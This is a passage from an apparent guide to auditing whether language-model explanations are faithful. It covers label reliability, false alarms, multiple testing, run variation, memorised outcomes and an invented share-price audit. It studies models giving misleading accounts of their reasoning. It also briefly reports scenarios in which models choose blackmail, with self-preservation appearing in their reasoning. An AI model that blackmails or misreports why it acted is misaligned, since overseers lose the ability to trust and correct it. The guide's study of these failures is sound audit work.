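Step removal still measures how much an answer depends on particular pieces of text, and testers should report it that way, because a low score can mean either that the model ignored the step or that it could easily work the step out again. Removing part of the question is similarly ambiguous. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that models may keep classifying a text as positive or negative after a tester removes every word that expresses an opinion.

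### How far human labels count as the truth

These comparisons treat the human labels as correct, but the labellers couldn't see how the models reached their answers and had to rely on signs in the text, such as skipped steps, one-sided treatment of the options or unexplained reversals. Shen and colleagues report a κ between 0.81 and 0.97, but the two labellers had first discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle, so the figure doesn't show how often they would have agreed working separately. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct.

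About 58% of the unfaithful labels were for "spurious" reasoning, which includes gaps, contradictions and irrelevant steps. Under the instructions, flawed reasoning could still count as faithful, but the labellers probably could not reliably tell an honest gap from a misleading one by reading the text.

In one published example, a model had to say what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word came from Greek and had kept its meaning, and correctly concluded that it didn't stand for any phrase. The labellers marked this as unfaithful, saying it overturned earlier reasoning without an explanation, but the steps they cited contain no obvious reversal.

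The labels also changed between versions of the dataset. In Shen and colleagues' published counts, 52% of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers, compared with 69% in the version that Angdembay and colleagues used. With the earlier counts, wrongness alone would have had an AUC of about 0.64 instead of 0.70. Angdembay and colleagues also checked the codes for correct and wrong answers against the answers and found that the dataset's documentation had swapped them. Anyone trusting the documentation would have swapped the last two columns of the table above.

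The judge's high score needs similar caution. The judge read the same text as the labellers and was told to look for much the same faults, so their agreement may show only that it reads as a careful person would. Labels of this kind are useful for finding suspicious explanations. Before claiming that a detector identifies the real cause of an answer, a tester should also try it on cases where an experiment has established that cause.

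### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. Suppose 10% of the bank model's explanations are rationalizations, and a detector is right 80% of the time about both rationalizations and genuine explanations. Among 1,000 explanations, it catches 80 of the 100 rationalizations but also flags 180 of the 900 genuine ones:

share of alarms that are correct = 80 ÷ (80 + 180) ≈ 31%

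The share depends heavily on how common the fault is. Here is the same detector in four settings:

| Setting | Unfaithful explanations | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in *FaithCoT-Bench* | 45% | 77% |
| Correct answers in *FaithCoT-Bench* | 14% | 39% |
| The bank's model | 10% | 31% |
| A model that rarely rationalizes | 1% | 4% |

A flag from a detector that seems dependable on a benchmark full of unfaithful chains may therefore be a poor basis for calling a particular explanation unfaithful in ordinary use. The absence of a flag is more reliable, since only 20 of the 740 explanations the detector doesn't flag at the bank (2.7%) are rationalizations.

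False alarms also distort estimates of how common the fault is. The detector flags 260 of the 1,000 explanations, so a tester who reported a rationalization rate of 26% would more than double the true figure. If the tester knows the detector's error rates, the correction is simple:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.26 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10

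This only works if the error rates in the new setting are the same as those the tester measured in the original one. *FaithCoT-Bench* gives a reason to doubt that, since the judge did much worse on wrong answers than on correct ones.

Cutting false alarms helps more than catching every rationalization. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of genuine explanations instead of 20%, about 82% of its alarms would be correct. If a second detector of the original quality also flagged an explanation, and the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated, the chance that it was a rationalization would rise from 31% to 64%. Two language models may share mistakes, though, so editing the input would be a better second check.

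### Trying many possible causes

Someone who tests enough possible causes will by chance find some that seem to matter. Finance has had this problem for decades, because researchers have searched the same share-price records for predictors of which shares will earn higher returns. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) note in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* that this search has produced hundreds of papers and predictors. They argue that a new predictor should need a t-statistic above 3.0, rather than the usual 2 or so, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false.

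A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose researchers test 1,000 predictors, only 20 of which really work, and at the usual threshold they have an 80% chance of detecting each one that does:

| Threshold for t | Real predictors found | False predictors found | Findings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 16 | 49 | About 25% |
| 3.0 | 8 | 3 | About 75% |

The higher threshold removes nearly all the false findings, but it also misses half of the real predictors that the lower one would have found. The better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An investor may prefer to miss a real predictor, while someone checking a bank for discrimination may prefer to follow up some false leads.

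The right threshold also depends on how many tests the researcher ran. The Bonferroni correction, a strict method, divides the usual 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. This requires a t-statistic of about 3.0 for 20 tests and about 3.5 for 100. A threshold of 3.0 may therefore be too low if a researcher has tried hundreds of predictors and published one.

The same thing can happen with a prompt. Suppose a tester edits 40 details of a loan application, none of which affects the bank's model. At the usual 5% threshold, about two will appear to matter, and the chance of at least one false finding is 87% if the tests are independent. If one of the two is the postcode, the tester can easily think of a believable explanation. Trying several wordings, judges or ways of scoring creates the same problem, even if the tester reports only the final version.

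Arcuschin and colleagues dealt with this in their study of hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They had language models suggest factors that might influence each decision, then tested the factors on progressively larger samples. They corrected for the number of factors and for checking the results repeatedly. Without the second correction, a tester who checks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. They found influences they hadn't specified in advance, such as formal writing and fluency in Spanish. They also found the biases about gender, race, religion and ethnicity that earlier researchers had identified by hand, which suggests that the corrections hadn't made the tests too strict to detect real effects.

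Probes involve a less obvious search, because a model has many layers and researchers often report the one where the probe works best. Angdembay and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly shuffling the labels and picking the best layer again. One of their probes on Llama had an AUC of 0.759 for distinguishing faithful from post hoc chains with correct answers, but it didn't pass this check (p = 0.19). The corresponding probe on Qwen had a lower AUC, 0.701, but passed (p = 0.014). The data included only 26 post hoc chains from Llama, so the failed check doesn't show that Llama lacks the information.

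Testers should therefore count every comparison they made, including the ones they abandoned. Confirming a finding on new cases is even better. If the postcode seems to matter in one set of applications, the tester can edit only the postcode in another set. That second test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter how many comparisons the first search included.

### Differences between identical runs

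A single output is also poor evidence because the model might have answered differently if asked again. Answers often vary even at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always pick the most probable next token and should in principle prevent this. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of models that write web software, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail when the same model attempted them twice at temperature zero. For another model the figure was 104 of 820 (12.7%), and its success rate on one project fell from 60% to 25%.

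Writing software takes many steps, so small differences have more chances to add up than they would in a single loan decision. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found a lower average across 14 models, with 5.4% of results changing between two runs. The models ranged from no changes for Gemini 3.7 Flash to changes on 32 of 294 questions for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A tester therefore has to measure each model's variation separately.

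If 11.5% of the bank model's decisions change when the same input is run again, and 15% change after an edit to the postcode, roughly three-quarters of the decisions that change after the edit would probably have changed anyway. Picking one of them as an example of discrimination would be misleading.

In their hint test, Angdembay and colleagues counted a correct answer as dependent on the hint if the model had got the problem wrong without it. But when Llama tried those problems once more without the hint, it solved 59% of them. Only 47 of the 185 problems stayed wrong through two further attempts. In many of the other cases, the model might have reached the right answer without the hint, in which case omitting the hint from its reasoning wouldn't have been unfaithful. The repeat runs used a higher temperature, so some variation was expected, but the researchers' labels came from just one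 run with the hint and one without.

Harmless changes to the prompt can also affect a model's answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that even adding "Please answer this question" can make a model less accurate. The company running the model can matter too, since Pan and Pan found that a model with the same name behaved quite differently on two services. A tester should alternate between the original and edited applications on the same service.

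Rerunning a whole question shows how much the answer varies, but not which part of the reasoning affected it. *Thought Branches* (2025) recommends keeping the reasoning up to a chosen sentence and having the model write the rest many times. The tester then compares continuations that keep the sentence's content with ones that lack it. This also shows whether the model brings a deleted idea back later, which would make the idea seem less important in an ordinary removal test. The study applied the method to scenarios in which models sometimes choose blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had little effect on that choice, though someone reading a single chain of reasoning could easily take self-preservation as the motive.

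## A worked audit of an AI explanation of a share-price forecast

Suppose a language model reads the morning's news and figures about Norvale, a fictional maker of kitchen appliances, and forecasts that the shares will fall that day. Its main stated reason is that the company has just issued a profit warning, a statement that profits will be lower than investors expect. This explanation mixes claims about the market with claims about the model, so a tester has to separate them before checking any.

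### Three claims in one explanation

The market claim is that the warning moved the share price. The model claim is that the warning moved the model's forecast. The report claim is that the text correctly describes how the model used the warning. Any one of them can be true while the other two are false:

| What happened | Market claim | Model claim | Report claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning sank the shares. The model forecasts a fall for nearly every small company, but cited the warning. | True | False | False |
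| The whole market slumped, and investors shrugged off the warning. The model relied on the warning but cited the company's debt. | False | True | False |
| The whole market slumped, and investors shrugged off the warning. The model ignored it too, relied on recent prices and said so. | False | False | True |

According to this explanation, the model used the warning, so the report claim can be true only if the model claim is. The report claim could still be false when the model claim is true, for example if the explanation leaves out something that mattered more than the warning. A correct forecast doesn't show whether either claim is true, since the shares could fall for a reason that played no part in the model's forecast.

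### Explanations that investors already receive

Brokers now offer AI-written accounts of why prices move. In August 2025, the American broker Robinhood announced that all its British customers would get digests that "summarise why a particular stock may be moving" (Robinhood, 2025). Robinhood's *Cortex Digests* describes a similar service for American customers who pay $5 a month. It refers cautiously to what "may be driving" a price, but also advertises the "key drivers" of price movements.

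Robinhood's *Cortex Digests methodology* lists the digests' sources, which include news services, analysts' ratings and customers' own trading. It mentions checks on factual consistency, style and compliance, and warns that accuracy isn't guaranteed. It doesn't describe any test of whether the events in a digest moved the price, so a digest could report those events accurately and still name the wrong cause.

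*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) cites surveys in which 54% to 70% of investors had used AI for investment information or decisions. Baldinger also found that investors on one American platform who adopted an AI assistant moved 7.6 percentage points of their investment from individual shares to index funds, which spread risk. AI advice can therefore help investors whether or not its explanations are faithful.

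### What studies of financial explanations have measured

Some systems use one model to make the forecast and another to explain it. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, trained a conventional forecasting program on 30 characteristics of American shares, such as momentum and volatility. They then calculated SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features that went into it, and tracked how each feature's importance changed over six months. A language model, Qwen3, turned these figures into a narrative. Their main measure is

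evidence faithfulness = factual claims that cite permitted evidence and match it ÷ all factual claims

They gave the language model progressively more of the analysis ready-made. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter version:

| Evidence supplied | Evidence faithfulness | Accuracy on changes over time | Accuracy on which feature overtook which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly figures | 0.696 | 0.340 | 0.525 |
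| Plus calculated changes and trends | 0.903 | 0.990 | 0.573 |
| Plus a list of which features had overtaken others | 0.996 | 0.931 | 1.000 |

Doing the arithmetic beforehand prevents errors, but part of the gain comes from giving the language model the answers that the test scores. The measure also compares the narrative only with evidence about the forecasting program, so it doesn't test what moved the shares or why the language model produced those words.

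Kim and colleagues also tried adding past periods in which the features' importance had changed in a similar way. Evidence faithfulness fell to 0.989, but the average rating from ten non-expert readers rose from 3.16 to 3.62 out of 5. In an earlier check, those periods had predicted later returns barely better than periods picked at random. The readers may have found the extra material more useful than it was, although ten people are too few to be sure.

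When a language model makes the decision itself, its explanation can contain visible mistakes. Yuan, Zhang and Ma (2025), in *Exploring the Reliability of Self-Explanation and Its Relationship with Classification*, had three small models classify German credit applications and checked 100 explanations from each. Depending on the model and the type of case, 16% to 32% of the explanations contained a factual error, and 52% to 82% contained contradictory reasoning, such as treating a bad attribute as a point in the applicant's favour. They call the test for contradictions "causality", but it measures logical consistency, not whether the stated reason affected the answer.

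Yuan and colleagues also report that flawed explanations went together with wrong classifications, but their statistics don't show this. The published values match a test of whether four combinations (flawed or sound explanation, right or wrong answer) were equally common, which doesn't measure whether flawed explanations and wrong answers were associated. For one set of 50 applications, the values imply that Gemma-2-2B got either all of them right or all of them wrong, so its accuracy couldn't have varied with the quality of its explanations.

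*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) comes closer to testing the model claim. It asked models which way each feature in a financial table had pushed their answer, and their replies matched SHAP only slightly more than half the time. However, SHAP is an imperfect standard. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, the feature that another attribution method ranked first came eleventh under SHAP.

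Evidence about trading models is often weaker than it looks. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders whose written plans favoured buying were more likely to place buy orders, and concluded that the reasoning drives the trading. But if buying had already been chosen before the plan was written, that choice would explain both the plan and the order. *TRACE* (2026) instead deleted the news that its forecasting system had cited. The system's accuracy fell as more was deleted, so the news did contribute to the forecasts overall, though any single explanation could still be wrong.

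### When the model remembers the outcome

A model asked to forecast a share price may have already seen the outcome in its training data. On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares traded up about 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its stock-market code and the date, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model could answer "unknown", but it gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If the model had also been given the announcement and had cited the loan as its reason, it might have correctly explained why the shares rose but not why it predicted the rise.

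A model's memory of past events can mislead an audit. If the model recalls a fall in the share price from the company's name and the date, deleting the profit warning changes nothing, and the tester may conclude that the model ignores such warnings. But the warning may also be what triggers the recall. Deleting it then changes the forecast, and the model appears to have reasoned from the warning when it had only used it to identify the event.

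Gao and colleagues measure memory with the same bare question:

lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

A score near 1 means that the model commits to an answer without being given any evidence. About 23% of the company-days up to 2023 scored at least 0.95. None of the 7,806 from 2024, after the model's training data ended, reached 0.0001. The model's forecasts from news headlines were also more closely related to returns where the score was high, which suggests that memory had affected them. A high score is therefore a good reason to exclude a case, but a low score is less conclusive. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) points out that a different prompt might still bring the memory out.

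Telling the model to ignore information after a given date doesn't stop it from using that information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, then asked whether economic growth in later quarters had exceeded 2.5%. It was right 98% of the time for quarters covered by its training data and 40% of the time for quarters after that data ended.

Hiding names and dates works better for tables of numbers than for text. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced both with codes in data on Chinese shares and had ten models try to identify the companies and dates. The best model got both the company (within five guesses) and the approximate date in only 1.5% of cases. By contrast, Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o could name the company in more than 85% of disguised earnings calls from each of seven large technology companies. A profit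 warning is text, so hiding names and dates may not stop a model from recognising a well-known company.

Hiding names and dates also exposes reasons that can't have come from the data. The trading model in Zhu and colleagues' study received only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. When it could see company names, it justified buying Kweichow Moutai partly by calling the company a "liquor leader", which it must have known from training. When names were hidden but dates were visible, it wrote of another share that "fundamental support remains strong", although it had been given no information about any company's business. When both were hidden, it cited only figures it had been given.

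Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, also disguised the names of products and executives. As a control, they shuffled their system's scores among the shares, and the scores' small correlation with returns disappeared. They take this as a sign that the original signal was legitimate, but shuffling would also destroy a signal that came from the model's memory.

It is safest to use events from after the training data ended, and ideally to record the forecast before anyone knows the outcome, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does for economic statistics. A tester who needs older events can use a model trained only on text that predates them, such as those in *DatedGPT* (2026).

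In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) altered news, prices and other data for ten well-known American companies, and 69% to 82% of the forecasts from five trading systems stayed the same. They conclude that the systems were mostly recalling the past. But a sensible forecaster would also ignore an unimportant change, so a tester needs to know which items matter before attributing an unchanged forecast to memory.

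### Running the audit

The numbers in the rest of this section are invented. Norvale issued its warning at 7 a.m., before the market opened, on a date after the model's training data ended. It announced the chief executive's resignation in the same statement. The shares had already fallen 20% over the previous six weeks, and the model's input included those prices.

The tester first lists what must be true if the explanation is correct: the warning lowered the price, made a forecast of a fall more likely, and affected the forecast more than anything else in the input. The tester also lists the other items in the input that might have affected the forecast, here the resignation and the six-week slide.

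The tester will run each version of the input 200 times and treat 10 percentage points as the smallest effect worth reporting. The tester will count the model claim as supported if the whole 95% interval for the warning's effect lies above 10 points, contradicted if it all lies below, and undetermined otherwise. The word "mainly" is supported if the warning's effect exceeds every other item's by clearly more than 10 points, and contradicted if another item's effect exceeds the warning's by that margin.

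The tester then runs the original twice to measure the noise and makes the edits. To delete the warning, the tester removes every reference to it, including one in an analyst's note from the same morning. To reverse it, the tester replaces it with a statement that profits will beat expectations. The irrelevant item is a story about Norvale sponsoring a marathon.

| Version of the input | "Fall" forecasts in 200 runs | Decrease from the original, in points (95% interval) |
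|---|---|---|
| Original | 172 (86%) | – |
| Original, repeated | 170 (85%) | 1 (−6 to 8) |
| Warning deleted | 116 (58%) | 28 (20 to 36) |
| Warning reversed | 44 (22%) | 64 (57 to 71) |
| Resignation deleted | 168 (84%) | 2 (−5 to 9) |
| Six-week slide replaced with flat prices | 64 (32%) | 54 (46 to 62) |
| Marathon story added | 174 (87%) | −1 (−8 to 6) |
| Company renamed and dates removed | 170 (85%) | 1 (−6 to 8) |

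The warning affected the forecast. Reversing the warning confirms the direction of this effect but exaggerates its size, because the reversal adds good news as well as removing bad news. The fall in the share price, which the explanation omits, affected the forecast by 26 points more than the warning did (95% interval 17 to 35). Both findings still hold if the tester widens the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons.

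Next, in 100 separate conversations, the tester falsely tells the model that it predicted a rise and asks why. The model gives confident reasons in 70 of them, compared with 96 out of 100 when the tester correctly says it predicted a fall. In 31 of the 70, it cites the profit warning as a reason for the rise, arguing that the price already reflects the bad news. A confident explanation that cites the warning is therefore weak evidence that the warning produced the forecast.

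For the prediction test, the tester picks 200 other companies without looking at the model's forecasts for them. Observers who know only the Norvale forecast predict 140 of these forecasts correctly. When they also see the Norvale explanation, they predict 146 correctly, a simulatability gain of 0.10 that could easily be chance. A simple rule that predicts a "fall" forecast whenever the shares have recently dropped gets 164 right. This result agrees with the edits, since the rule uses the factor that the explanation left out.

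If the model's weights are available, the tester can also suppress the internal features that respond to profit warnings. Suppose this lowers the probability of a "fall" forecast from 0.86 to 0.63, while suppressing the features for falling prices lowers it to 0.37 and suppressing random features leaves it at 0.85. Those results would support the same ranking, in which falling prices affect the forecast more than the profit warning does.

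Testing the market claim requires price data. In an event study, Norvale's shares fell 7.9% more than expected on the day, while their ordinary daily variation is 1.8%. Something in the statement almost certainly moved the price but, as with the product recall earlier, the event study can't separate the warning's effect from the resignation's. Data on other companies' warnings would show how a warning usually affects a share price, but couldn't establish how much this one did.

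### Combining results that conflict

The results for Norvale mostly agree, but many audits will be less tidy. The tester should fix a rule for conflicts before seeing any results, such as this one:

1. Give each claim its own verdict, and don't average them. Strong evidence about the share price can't make up for a false account of the model.
2. Look at the controls first. If the irrelevant story changes the forecast, or the model seems to remember the outcome, the model and report claims are undetermined.
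3. Put edits ahead of prediction scores, because a false reason can also predict well.
4. When edits conflict with each other or with internal evidence, find a possible explanation and test it. If deleting the warning does nothing but reversing it does, for instance, the price slide may be enough to produce the forecast by itself, so the tester should remove both together.
5. If the conflict remains, call the claim undetermined.

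The third point is the most debatable, because someone who only wants to anticipate the model's next forecast may reasonably care more about prediction. But the aim of this audit is to find out whether the stated reason was a cause, and an edit tests that more directly.

### Wording the verdicts

Each verdict should name the claim, give the size of the effect and keep to what the tests covered. Norvale happens to need all three:

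| Verdict | Wording |
|---|---|
| Supported (model claim) | "The profit warning made this model more likely to forecast a fall in Norvale's shares. Deleting it cut such forecasts from 86% to 58%, with 200 runs of each version." |
| Contradicted (report claim) | "The explanation calls the profit warning the main reason for the forecast. The recent fall in the share price, which the explanation omits, had about twice the effect." |
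| Undetermined (market claim) | "Norvale's shares fell much more than expected after the profit warning. The company announced its chief executive's resignation at the same time, so the data can't show how much of the fall was due to the warning." |

Testers should not summarise "undetermined" as "no problems found", because any explanation would then look good in an audit with too few runs. When the verdict is "contradicted", the tester can usually offer a better explanation. For Norvale, it would be "The model forecasts a fall mainly because the shares have been falling for six weeks, and partly because of today's profit warning."
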